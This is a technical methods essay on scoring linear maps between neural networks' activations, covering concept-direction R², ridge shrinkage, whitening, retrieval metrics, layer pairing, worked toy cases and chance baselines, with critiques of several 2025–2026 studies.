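Total R² is the average of the R² values along the axes, weighted by the variance along each axis. If a concept lies along an axis with 1% of the variance, a map that loses it completely and predicts everything else perfectly still has an R² of 0.99.

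The missing statistic is R² along the concept's own direction. For a unit vector $v$ in B,

$$R^2_v=1-\frac{\sum_i(v^\top e_i)^2}{\sum_i\big(v^\top(b_i-\bar b)\big)^2}.$$

If $v$ is the weight vector of a probe on B, this is the share of the variance in the probe's scores that the mapped activations reproduce. Total R² gives only a weak guarantee about it. The error along $v$ can't exceed the whole error, so if $v$ carries a share $p$ of the variance, then

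$$R^2_v\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-R^2}{p}.$$

When a map's total R² is 0.99, its R² along a direction with 1% of the variance can be as low as 0, and along one with 0.1% it can be as low as −9. A low total is just as uninformative about a single direction, because a map with a total R² of 0.3 may still predict that direction perfectly.

A high $R^2_v$ shows that B's activation along $v$ is linearly predictable from A's activations, but it doesn't establish that the two networks share a concept direction. The prediction could rely on something correlated with the concept, such as the wording of the texts, and the map might send A's own direction for the concept to a direction other than $v$ in B.

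### Penalties, large coordinates and whitening

The ridge penalty introduces a bias of its own. Let $u_j$ be a principal axis of A, let $s_j$ be the sum of squared activations along it, and let $M_0$ be the map without a penalty. The ridge map satisfies

$$M u_j=\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}\,M_0u_j .$$

An axis with $s_j=99\lambda$ keeps 99% of its effect, while one with $s_j=\lambda/9$ keeps 10%. Shrinkage usually improves total R² on new texts because coefficients for low-variance axes are noisy. But a concept direction that lies partly on a low-variance axis loses that part, which changes both where it points in B and its length. Choosing $\lambda$ to maximize total R² mostly suits the high-variance axes.

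The same $\lambda$ also has different effects in different models. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses $\lambda = 1.0$ for every pair, which shrinks the fitted map more when the source model has small activations than when it has large ones.

A few coordinates with very large variance in the target activations can determine the score. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have standard deviations of 1, that coordinate accounts for 71% of the variance, so a map that predicts only that coordinate has an R² of 0.71. A large constant offset doesn't have this effect, because centring removes it.

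The standard remedy is whitening, which replaces $b-\bar b$ with $C_B^{-1/2}(b-\bar b)$, where $C_B$ is the covariance of B's activations, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Total R² then becomes the unweighted average of the $R^2_j$. For a ridge map with a fixed penalty, whitening the target changes only the score, because the predictions are the same once the whitening is undone. Whitening the source changes the map itself, because ridge then shrinks all of A's axes by the same factor. It also changes a Procrustes fit, as in the study by Shang and colleagues.

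Whitening doesn't make the score sensitive to concepts, though. In 4,096 dimensions, each axis gets a weight of about 0.024%, so a concept that carried 1% of the original variance now gets about 1/41 of its former weight. Most of the score comes from axes along which the activations barely varied before whitening, and many of these may be noise. Computing $R^2_v$ directly avoids both problems.

### The choice of texts

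The variances in these formulas depend on the set of texts used. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the texts contain a concept and the group means lie a distance $\Delta$ apart along $v$. The concept then contributes $f(1-f)\Delta^2$ to the variance along $v$, which is $0.25\Delta^2$ when half of the texts contain it and about $0.01\Delta^2$ when 1% do. Failing to reconstruct the concept therefore adds only about 1/25 as much squared error when the map is fitted on general text, where the concept is rare.

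Gorbett and Jana's experiments with text-embedding models show how much this can matter. They trained a classifier on the target model's embeddings and applied it to embeddings mapped from another model. The table gives accuracies for maps from Qwen's embedding model.

| Target model and task | Map fitted on the task's texts | Map fitted on generic text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, question types | 95.6% | 58.4% |
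| Mistral, question types | 96.6% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI, news topics | 91.9% | 79.7% |
| Mistral, news topics | 92.4% | 71.4% |

The generic text came from Wikipedia and film reviews. It probably varies widely in topic but contains few questions, which would explain why scores fell more on the question task. The losses of more than 30 points on that task are hard to reconcile with Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that the relationship between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. Adding 128 examples from the task to the fitting data raised the two question scores to 83.6% and 87.4%, but new classifiers trained on 128 examples alone reached 82.8% and 82.2%.

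Fitting on text that contains the concept also has a drawback, because the concept is then no longer strictly held out. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* distinguishes its maps from earlier ones that other researchers fitted on the same data they used to derive their steering vectors. A reasonable compromise is to fit on general text and report $R^2_v$ on separate texts that contain the concept.

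Even among ordinary sentences, how well two models agree depends on which pairs of sentences are compared. Wu and Khosla compared pairs of models from a set of 16 language models, correlating the distances between sentences in one model with the distances between the same sentences in the other. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences and about 0.10 over pairs of close neighbours only. Correlations generally fall when the range of values narrows, so part of the drop is expected. But a true statement and its negation are likely to be close neighbours, and a correlation over all pairs gives such pairs little weight.

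They also propose a check for fitted maps. Researchers fit the map on normal sentences, freeze it, and alter the sentences for the source model only, for example by changing the scope of a "not". If the score hardly changes, it did not depend much on the altered feature. In a version of this test that uses distances instead of a map, changing logical scope reduced agreement more than the other changes to meaning or structure they tried.

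### Retrieval scores

Researchers can check whether each predicted activation is recognizable instead of measuring its error. Hollowell scored emotion directions this way. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted an orthogonal map between a French-trained model and GPT-2 on 194 word pairs. The nearest neighbour of the predicted activation was the correct translation for 69% of 48 new pairs. The figure was 25% when the target was an English model that had failed to learn grammar.

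Sudakov and colleagues use three scores of this kind that compare activations directly:

- Recall@1 is the share of test inputs for which the true target activation nearest to the prediction is the right one.
- Precision@1 reverses the search: it is the share for which the prediction nearest to the true activation is the right one.
- Jaccard@5 finds each input's five nearest neighbours among the source activations and its five nearest among the mapped activations, then divides the number in common by the number in either set. Three shared neighbours out of five give 3/7, or 0.43.

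Recall@1 and Precision@1 depend only on which candidate is nearest, not on how much nearer it is than the others. They also depend heavily on the choice of candidates. If every test prompt has a different topic, a map that preserves only topic can score well. To test whether the map also preserves truth value, the candidates would need to include true and false versions of the same statement.

When predictions point in the right direction but are shrunk much too far, they cluster around the mean. Recall@1 then falls sharply, because the true activation nearest to each prediction is often the one closest to the mean. Precision@1 can stay high, because the prediction nearest to a true activation may still be the one that points in its direction.

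Jaccard@5 measures whether the map preserves the source's neighbourhoods, and it doesn't use the target's activations. Any rotation of the source space scores 1, even one unrelated to the target model, so the score reflects the map more than the pair of models.

Comparing neighbourhoods in the source and the target would take the target into account, but it still wouldn't test whether the two share directions. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes a model trained on two artificial languages. In one setting, more data made the two languages' activations similar in their distances and neighbourhoods, yet a linear probe trained on one language still didn't work well on the other.

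### Which layers to pair

All these scores also depend on which layers researchers compare. They usually match layers by relative depth, which pairs layer 14 of a 28-layer model with layer 16 of a 32-layer one. They can also try every pair and keep the best score, but the best of several hundred scores will be partly luck, so it needs to be checked on new texts.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) matches each layer of one model to several layers of the other. The method first matches individual coordinates between every pair of layers across the two models, then distributes the layers to minimize the total mismatch while using all layers equally. The paper scores reconstructions by the correlation between real and reconstructed coordinates on held-out data. Unlike R², this score counts every coordinate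 equally. Between Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 3B, the correlation was 0.432, compared with 0.380 for the best single-layer matches.

Some of that advantage comes from averaging several layers. When Shah and Khosla scrambled which layers were matched but still averaged over several, the score for this pair was 0.411. The scrambled version beat the best single layers in four of six model pairs.

Gorbett and Jana mapped activations between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at six depths and passed the results to the target model's output layer. Layers up to three-quarters of the way through gave no correct answers to test questions, while the last layers gave 70% correct in one direction and 58% in the other. They infer that the models are linearly compatible only near the output. But an output layer isn't trained to read middle-layer activations, even those of its own model, so the failures may have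 little to do with the maps. The reported residuals of about $10^{-12}$ also don't establish a perfect fit at those depths. With 1.55 million token pairs and only a few thousand coefficients per output coordinate, a residual that small more likely reflects the solver's numerical accuracy than the prediction error.

### Many-to-many layer maps in 42 model pairs

The October 2026 study by Sudakov and colleagues is the broadest comparison of these choices. They compared the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on the 1,030 training conversations of LIMA, a collection of varied instructions, and tested them on its 300 test prompts.

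Their method, MATCHA, predicts all of the target's layers together. If $X^s$ holds the source activations with one row per layer, the prediction is

$$\hat X^t=Z+\mathrm{FF}(Z),\qquad Z=\alpha(X^s)\,X^sW .$$

Each row of $\alpha(X^s)$ weights the source layers' contributions to one target layer. The weights in each row sum to 1 and depend on the input. $W$ is a matrix shared by all layers, and FF is a small nonlinear network. Training minimizes the mean squared error over all layers.

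The relative-depth baseline uses the same $W$, kind of network and training as MATCHA but builds each target layer from one source layer, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the layer weights. Command-V, an earlier method, fits a separate linear regression for each relative-depth pair. The CKA baseline uses fixed weights based on a similarity score between layers. HOT is an optimal-transport method based on Shah and Khosla's. The table gives averages over the 18 pairs in which the target has more layers than the source.

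| Method | Recall@1 | Precision@1 | Jaccard@5 | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.808 | 0.962 | 0.413 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.686 | 0.856 | 0.381 | 0.664 |
| HOT | 0.037 | 0.401 | 0.263 | 0.652 |
| Command-V | 0.627 | 0.465 | 0.325 | 0.601 |
| CKA | 0.567 | 0.464 | 0.217 | 0.597 |

MATCHA also ranked first on average when the source had more layers and when both models had the same number. In the equal-depth pairs, its Recall@1 was 0.833, against 0.727 for relative depth, so its advantage doesn't come only from correcting for different depths. The learned weights mostly follow relative depth but spread over a band of neighbouring layers.

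The reconstruction errors also favour MATCHA, by widely varying amounts. From Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B, its error was 0.724, about half relative depth's 1.481, but from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B the two were nearly equal, at 0.071 and 0.073. Versions trained with fixed weights did worse, so Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layer correspondences may depend on the input. But in their error table, replacing the trained model's weights with their average over inputs gave the lowest error in 21 of the 42 pairs, against 15 for the input-dependent version. The averaged version failed badly on some of the other pairs, though.

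These errors don't measure what share of the variance the maps predict. With Llama-3.2-1B as the source, MATCHA's error was 7.8 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.071 for Llama-3.2-3B, yet on normalized activations Gemma had the lower validation loss, 0.093 against 0.174. The normalization divides each layer by a single standard deviation, computed over all its coordinates and inputs, so large coordinates still dominate the loss within a layer. Subtracting the loss from 1 doesn't give R² either, because that standard deviation includes constant differences between coordinates, which a map could predict without using the input.

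The last column of the table gives the AUC of a probe that predicts whether a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. The researchers trained the probe on the target model and applied it to mapped source activations. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. MATCHA and relative depth are first and second on every measure in the table, but the measures rank the other methods differently. HOT almost never retrieves the right activation, yet its probe AUC is only 0.012 below that of relative depth. Command-V retrieves the right activation 63% of the time, but the probe works much less well on its mapped activations.

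Shrinkage might explain the result for HOT. Its Precision@1 is ten times its Recall@1, as one would expect if its predictions were too close to the mean. Shrinking all predictions by the same factor also doesn't change how a probe ranks them.

The rankings by error and by probe transfer also differ among variants of MATCHA. Without the nonlinear network, the method didn't have the lowest or second-lowest error in any of the 42 pairs, but it gave the best probe transfer in 11, more than any other method. Full MATCHA was next, with 9. The network may reduce error along high-variance directions that the probe doesn't use.

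The rankings may also differ because a perfect reconstruction would reproduce the target's own probe scores, which track the target's mistakes, while the transfer is meant to detect the source's mistakes. Researchers could separate these explanations by computing $R^2_v$ along the probe's weight vector for each method and comparing it with the AUC.

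## Four worked cases in which the two scores disagree

In a small artificial example, we can choose what two models have in common, then check which scores detect it. Suppose two models process statements, half of which are true. In model A, every activation has two coordinates, $a=(s,c)$. The concept $c$ is truth, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so its variance is 1. The strong feature $s$ is the length of the statement, measured from the average and scaled to a variance of 99. Length and truth are independent. The difference of means for truth is $(0,2)$, so A's concept direction is $(0,1)$.

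For each version of model B, we compute four scores:

- The fitted alignment cosine comes from an orthogonal map fitted to the one pair of concept directions. It is 1 in every case, as it is for any single pair.
- Total R² comes from a reconstruction map fitted by least squares on the activations.
- R² along the concept direction comes from the same map.
- The last score is the cosine between A's concept direction, after this map, and B's native direction.

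With unlimited data and no ridge penalty, the reconstruction map is

$$M=E[ba^\top]\,E[aa^\top]^{-1},\qquad E[aa^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}99&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

### Case 1: B is a rotation of A

Let $b=(-c,s)$, the same 90-degree rotation as in the earlier four-statement example. Least squares recovers this rotation exactly and maps A's concept direction onto B's, so all four scores are 1.

### Case 2: B shares only the strong feature

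Let $b=(s,c')$, where $c'$ is 1 for statements in the past tense and −1 for the rest, independently of truth and length. Someone has mislabelled B's tense direction "truth". The map is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}99&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1/99&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map predicts length perfectly and always predicts 0 for tense. The error has a variance of 1 out of a total of 100, so total R² is 0.99, but R² along B's supposed truth direction is 0. The map sends A's truth direction to the zero vector, so the cosine between that image and any direction is undefined. The fitted alignment cosine is still 1, even though the alignment pairs truth in A with tense in B.

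A reconstruction map restricted to rotations and reflections can't send a direction to zero. It matches the length axes and must then send A's truth direction to B's tense direction or to its opposite. The cosine is 1 or −1, depending on a chance correlation in the sample. Total R² is still 0.98, but R² along the concept direction is −1 because the map predicts tense from truth, which is worse than always predicting the average.

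### Case 3: B shares only the concept

Let $b=(s',c)$, where $s'$ is another strong feature, such as formality, with a variance of 99 and no relation to length or truth. Now $M$ keeps the second coordinate and sends the first to zero. Total R² is 0.01 because $M$ predicts only 1 of the 100 units of variance. R² along the concept direction is 1, and $M$ sends A's truth direction exactly onto B's.

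A rotation also transfers the concept perfectly here, but its total R² is −0.98 because it has to use length as its prediction of formality. Rejecting every map with a negative R² would rule out this rotation, even for someone who only needs to transfer the concept.

### Case 4: the extraction data mix the concept with length

Let $b=a$, so the models are identical. We compute A's direction on balanced statements, but B's on a different set in which true statements tend to be longer. In that set, $s$ averages 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones. The difference of means in B is then $(6,2)$, and its cosine with A's direction is

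$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}}\approx 0.32 .$$

The fitting data were balanced, so the reconstruction map is the identity and both R² values are 1. The models' representations match exactly, and the low cosine comes entirely from how we extracted the direction.

The bias in the data doesn't need to be large. If $\rho$ is the correlation between truth and length in the extraction data, then

$$\cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+99\rho^2}} .$$

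A mean of ±3 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.30, since the standard deviation of length is nearly 10. A correlation of 0.10 is enough to lower the cosine to 0.71, because a concept with high variance easily contaminates one with low variance.

We can be more definite about the cause when R² is 1. If $b=Ma$ plus a constant for every input, then averaging over the true statements and over the false ones gives

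$$\mu_1^B-\mu_0^B=M(\mu_1^A-\mu_0^A).$$

The mapped difference of means therefore equals the native one whenever both come from the same inputs. With a perfect reconstruction map, a cosine below 1 must come from different inputs, labels or extraction formulas. To check whether the datasets are responsible, one can extract the direction from each dataset in the same model. In case 4, the two resulting directions have a cosine of 0.32. Xing and colleagues found cosines about that low between emotion directions computed from stories and from images within a single model.

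### The scores side by side

The last column refers to the four claims of sharing set out earlier: separate probes, correspondence under a map, relations to other concepts, and steering.

| Case | Fitted alignment cosine | Total R² | R² along the concept | Mapped and native cosine | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B is A rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All four |
| 2. B shares only length | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | Undefined | None |
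| 3. B shares only truth | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | Separate probes, correspondence and steering |
| 4. B is A, but its direction is contaminated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | Separate probes; the other three only after extracting the direction again |

In cases 1 and 3, the steering result follows from the cosine, because adding the mapped direction is the same as adding the native one. In case 4 the two differ, because B's extracted direction changes length three times as much as it changes truth. Case 3 provides no evidence about how truth relates to other concepts, because the models share no others.

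Fitting the alignment map to more than one direction doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we fit a rotation to two pairs of directions, one pair for the strong feature and one for the concept. In case 2 the two directions are at right angles in both models, so the fit is perfect and the cosine is 1. In case 4 they are at right angles in A but only 18 degrees apart in B, and the best rotation gives a cosine of 0.81. The score is therefore higher in case 2, where the models don't share the concept, than in case 4, where the models are identical.

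R² along the concept direction is the only one of the four scores that gives the correct result in every row, but it can still mislead if the extracted direction is wrong. In case 2, model B contains no information about truth. If we label the statements correctly in both models and extract both directions from statements in which length and truth are correlated, A's difference of means is $(6,2)$ and B's is $(6,0)$. The map sends A's difference exactly onto B's. Total R² is 0.99, and R² along B's extracted direction and the cosine are both 1, but all of this agreement is about length.

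Using the same biased data for both models is in one way worse than using it for only one, because it replaces a false alarm with a false match. Hollowell's bag-of-words baseline raises the same worry for emotions, with vocabulary in place of length. Balancing the extraction data by length fixes the toy case, leaving B's difference of means for truth at zero apart from sampling noise. The norm of that difference should be checked before anyone scales it to 1, because the cosine ignores norms and gives a score even when one vector is only noise.

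### Perfect prediction without matching concepts

All four cases involve a single concept. With many concepts, a map between two spaces can predict every concept perfectly even when no concept in one space has a recognizable partner in the other. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) prove this in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* for two sets of concept scores computed from the same network. One set comes from a concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-labelled concepts and then uses them to classify an image. The other comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature.

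Their construction starts with $m$ independent concepts $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The features in the other set are

$$y_j=\sum_{\ell=1}^m z_\ell+\epsilon z_j,\qquad \epsilon>0 .$$

Each feature is the number of concepts present, plus a small extra contribution from one of them. Adding up all the features gives $m+\epsilon$ times the number present, so we can recover every concept with a linear formula:

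$$z_j=\frac1\epsilon\Big(y_j-\frac{1}{m+\epsilon}\sum_k y_k\Big).$$

R² is therefore exactly 1. But the correlation between a feature and its own concept is

$$\frac{1+\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1+\epsilon)^2+m-1}},$$

which goes to 0 as $m$ grows. With 100 concepts and $\epsilon=0.1$, each feature has a correlation of 0.11 with its own concept and 0.10 with each of the others. Nobody looking at one feature could say which concept it belongs to.

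The example is fragile because the features are nearly copies of one another and the formula multiplies their tiny differences by ten. Noise equal to 1% of each feature's standard deviation would cut R² to about half. This fragility comes from requiring the features to be nonnegative mixtures, as sparse autoencoder features are. Ordinary activations don't have to meet that requirement. If we rotate 64 independent concepts with a matrix whose entries are all $\pm1/8$, every new coordinate has a correlation of $\pm0.125$ with every concept, and recovering the concepts doesn't amplify noise. As in case 1, but with more dimensions, the map carries every concept direction perfectly, and only a comparison that matches individual coordinates shows a difference.

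Rocchi and colleagues' experiments show a similar gap, but it is harder to interpret. For a ResNet-50 image model on a dataset of bird photographs, a sparse autoencoder's features predicted the labelled concept scores with an R² of 0.957. A score that averages the best correlations between individual features and concepts, in direction and in activity, was only 0.083. Part of this gap is expected, since the average includes all the features and many of them have no reason to match a labelled concept. But an untrained, randomly initialized autoencoder also had an R² of 0.850, so most of the 0.957 evidently doesn't depend on having learned any features. This problem was less severe on ImageNet, where the trained autoencoder had an R² of 0.709 and the untrained one 0.318.

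### Features that match and a dictionary that fails

The opposite disagreement appears in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) and a forum report based on it, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026). Features from separately trained models match closely by cosine, but one model's sparse autoencoder fails on the other's activations until a rotation is applied. McCann, an independent researcher working alone, used small models. One was a bracket-matching model with 104,000 parameters, and the others were nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, each trained from a different random starting point. The forum report describes the claim as untested at 10 billion parameters and above.

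McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model and matched their decoder directions. In the Pythia models, at least 99% of the features at intermediate layers had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann then applied one model's autoencoder to another's activations. The explained variance, which is the same as total R², fell as low as −2.11, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 after an orthogonal Procrustes fit between the two models' activations.

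We would expect both the failure and the recovery if the models use different coordinates. The cosines of 0.9 are harder to believe. McCann computed them directly between the decoder directions and mentions no rotation, but also reports that the fitted rotations look uniformly random. Under a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a feature's best match among 4,096 candidates would have a cosine of about 0.16.

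McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to rebuild its own model's activations, so if those are rotated, its learned directions should be too. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random numbers, with decoders that changed little during training. The high cosines would then reflect the shared start. This is a guess, because McCann doesn't say how the autoencoders were initialized.

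In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In one large autoencoder trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the models and autoencoders differ greatly in size, but a 99% match between different models would be surprising if autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features.

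The recovered reconstruction doesn't establish that the features match either. In the bracket-matching model, McCann also fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The autoencoder reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations of other models. Most of the recovery therefore requires only that the rotation align the means and covariances of the two sets of activations, much as matching length was enough for an R² of 0.99 in case 2.

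A more direct test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran one autoencoder on two Pythia models' activations and correlated each feature's values between the two models. The average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. Even with the rotation, only 15% to 51% of the features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation carries over some information about individual features, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

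## Chance levels and ceilings for agreement scores

McCann's rotation raised the average correlation between matching features to between 0.25 and 0.44. Whether that is a lot depends on two other numbers: the score that unrelated directions or models would get from the same procedure, and the highest score that imperfect data would allow if the models agreed completely. With both numbers, researchers can report how far a score lies between them:

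$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline}} .$$

A cosine of 0.5 is 83% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling if the baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6, but only 9% of the way if the baseline is 0.45 and the ceiling is 1.

### Four baselines

There is more than one kind of chance, and each baseline tests a different explanation for a high score.

| Baseline | What researchers change | Explanation it tests |
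|---|---|---|
| Random directions | They replace a concept direction with a random one | The map gives almost any direction a high score |
| Shuffled concept labels | They scramble which concept is which | Any labelling would score about as well |
| Shuffled input pairs | They scramble which activation in A goes with which in B, then refit the map | The map uses only the overall statistics of each model |
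| Untrained networks | They use randomly initialized models | The architecture or the scoring method produces the agreement |

Comparing against random directions matters most when a map stretches some axes far more than others. Such a map sends most of A's directions close to the same line in B, so a concept direction near that line will match nearly all of the mapped directions. In Xing and colleagues' leave-one-out test, replacing emotion vectors with random vectors of the same length reduced the held-out cosine to about zero.

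Directions drawn evenly from the whole space can be too easy to beat, though. In 4,096 dimensions their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.016, but real differences of means tend to lie along the axes where activations vary most. For random vectors with covariance $\Sigma$, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt D},\qquad D=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

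where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. If $D$ is 16, the standard deviation is 0.25, and a cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable whatever the model's width. A fairer baseline is the difference of means between two random groups of texts.

The baseline depends heavily on how researchers shuffle the concept labels. Xing and colleagues scramble the pairing of finished concept directions. In one use of this test, they compared emotion vectors from stories with emotion vectors from images inside the same model. For three of the image sources, the held-out cosines were 0.29–0.53, and all 27 comparisons were more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. For a fourth source, the face collection RAF-DB, the cosines were 0.08–0.21, and only four of nine comparisons exceeded that threshold. The test needs enough concepts to allow many pairings. Six emotions allow 720, but three concepts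 allow only six, so the correct pairing would score highest by chance at least one time in six.

The other way to estimate a chance level is to shuffle which texts belong to which concept before computing anything. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Four were transformers and the fifth was Mamba, a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a running summary instead of looking back at it. The researchers wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, averaged each model's activations within each category, and correlated the distances between these averages across models. The mean correlation was 0.914. Much of it came from code and non-English text, which every model placed far from everything else, and without those two categories it was 0.808. With shuffled category labels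 it was still 0.627 on average, and the real labels gave a higher correlation than only 95.2% of the shuffles.

A baseline that high suggests each shuffle gave the models the same random groups. Two models that arrange individual texts similarly will also arrange the averages of those groups similarly. The models' agreement about individual texts, a correlation of about 0.64, is probably enough to explain the baseline. Gabriel and colleagues instead attribute it to shallow properties such as word length and rarity, but in four of the five models those properties had correlations below 0.10 with the distances between texts. The score of 0.808 is about halfway from the baseline to 1, so the categories themselves add only modest evidence.

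### What a map can fit without correct pairs

Shuffling the input pairs removes all information about which activation in one model corresponds to which in the other. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Two Stages of Folding* for three models that predict protein shapes. For every pair of amino acids in a protein, each model has a vector that comes to encode the distance between them. Lu and colleagues whitened these vectors and fitted a Procrustes map from one model's vectors to another's. With the vectors correctly matched, R² in the later layers was about 0.9 from OpenFold to ESMFold and 0.75 from Boltz-1 to ESMFold.

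They then shuffled the pairs and refitted the map with several methods. Ridge regression still gave an R² of about 0.1 to 0.25, as did canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of axes along which two sets of activations correlate most strongly. The main text describes the shuffled scores for whitened Procrustes as near zero, but the appendix that compares the methods puts them near −1, about the same as for a random rotation.

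We would expect a score of −1 for shuffled pairs, as in case 2 of the toy example, where a rotation had to predict tense from truth. A prediction with the target's variance but no relation to it has twice the squared error of always predicting the mean. Ridge regression can avoid this by shrinking its predictions towards the mean, but a rotation can't shrink them. The very low shuffled score is therefore mostly a property of rotations, although Lu and colleagues treat it as a sign that the fitted rotation captures shared structure. The better evidence for shared structure is that the correctly paired score is far above 0.

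The positive scores for ridge regression are harder to explain, because a map that has learned only the target's mean scores 0 under the usual definition of R². Scores of 0.1 to 0.25 suggest either that the calculation measured variation from zero instead of from the mean, or that the shuffle preserved some real information, such as which protein a vector came from. Lu and colleagues say that these methods fit the overall statistics of the target, which is closer to the first explanation. In either case, a ridge R² of 0.2 on correctly paired data would not be evidence that the models share anything.

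An agreement score must beat the score for shuffled pairs, but this is a weak test. When Gabriel and colleagues scrambled the texts, the correlations between models' distances fell to around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. The real correlation was highest at the embedding layer, before the models had done any processing, where it reached 0.90 and 0.93 on two sets of texts. It was that high because the models received the same words. Shuffled pairs can't separate shared wording from a shared concept, so Hollowell's bag-of-words baseline was also needed.

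### A score that untrained networks pass

Shang and colleagues used a measure that cannot be interpreted without an untrained baseline. After aligning two models, they computed the offset between the models' activations for each input and took the cosine between the offsets for different inputs, $a_i-b_i$ and $a_j-b_j$. The average cosine was 0.87 to 0.96 in every condition, including between randomly initialized networks.

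The cause is a constant. Shang and colleagues add each model's mean back after the alignment, so every offset contains the same difference between the two means. If that difference has squared length $D_0^2$ and the rest of the offset has an average squared length of $V_0$, the cosine is about

$$\frac{D_0^2}{D_0^2+V_0},$$

which is 0.9 when $D_0^2=9V_0$. It can be this high even if the models have learned nothing about the inputs.

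The displacements behind the main results, $a_i-a_j$ and $b_i-b_j$, avoid this problem because subtracting two activations of the same model cancels its mean. Displacement cosines were near zero for untrained networks, while the averages for concepts in trained models ranged from 0.49 to 0.91. The two measures can differ greatly for the same pair of models. On individual captions, Llama3-8B and Bloomz-560M had an offset cosine of 0.994 and a displacement cosine of 0.611.

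The near-zero baseline makes it unlikely that architecture alone explains the displacement results. Overlapping training data could still explain them, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the language models learned from much of the same web text. The untrained autoencoder of Rocchi and colleagues reached an R² of 0.850, so baselines are not always near zero and researchers have to measure one for each score.

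### Flexible maps score higher

Shang and colleagues also tested how the choice of map affects the score when the right answer is known. They generated pairs of 64-dimensional, whitened representations with a preset correlation, fitted four kinds of map on 50,000 points, and measured displacement cosines on new points. Adding uniform scaling to a rotation did not change the scores, because a cosine does not depend on vector length.

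| Preset correlation | Rotation | Rotation and separate scaling of each axis | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Mean error over nine levels | −0.004 | +0.038 | +0.063 |

The rotation recovers the preset value almost exactly, while the full linear map overstates it by 0.06 on average. Overfitting is unlikely to be the cause, because the map has only 4,096 coefficients and the test points were not used to fit it.

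A better explanation is that the two maps average differently. Suppose that, once the models are aligned, axis $j$ has a correlation of $\rho_j$ between them, and that every axis has a variance of 1. A rotation gives all the axes equal weight, so with many axes its cosine is about the mean of the $\rho_j$. The best linear map multiplies axis $j$ by $\rho_j$, which shrinks the axes that the models don't share. Its cosine is about

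$$\frac{\sum_j\rho_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j\rho_j^2}\,\sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j\rho_j^2},$$

which is never lower than the mean. If half the axes have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half have none, the rotation scores 0.40 and the linear map 0.57. If all the axes had the same correlation, the scores would be equal, so the gap in the table suggests that Shang and colleagues' axes agreed to different degrees.

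The linear map's score is a valid measure of how close the best prediction comes to the target's direction, but the rotation's score measures average agreement over the whole space. Comparing a score from one kind of map with a score from the other therefore causes confusion.

Flexible maps also make it harder to tell which models are alike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. They adjusted each model with a full linear map to predict 4.5 million human choices. Then they generated artificial choices from one adjusted model, refitted all 20 models to those choices, and checked whether the model that generated them predicted new ones best.

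Even with 4.2 million artificial choices for training, the model that had generated the choices scored highest less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000 it did so less than half the time. The errors weren't random. One model, a version of CLIP, repeatedly scored highest on choices that other models had generated. Reducing every model to 500 principal components gave all the maps the same number of coefficients but didn't help. With more restricted maps, the true model scored highest more often, but predictions of human choices were less accurate.

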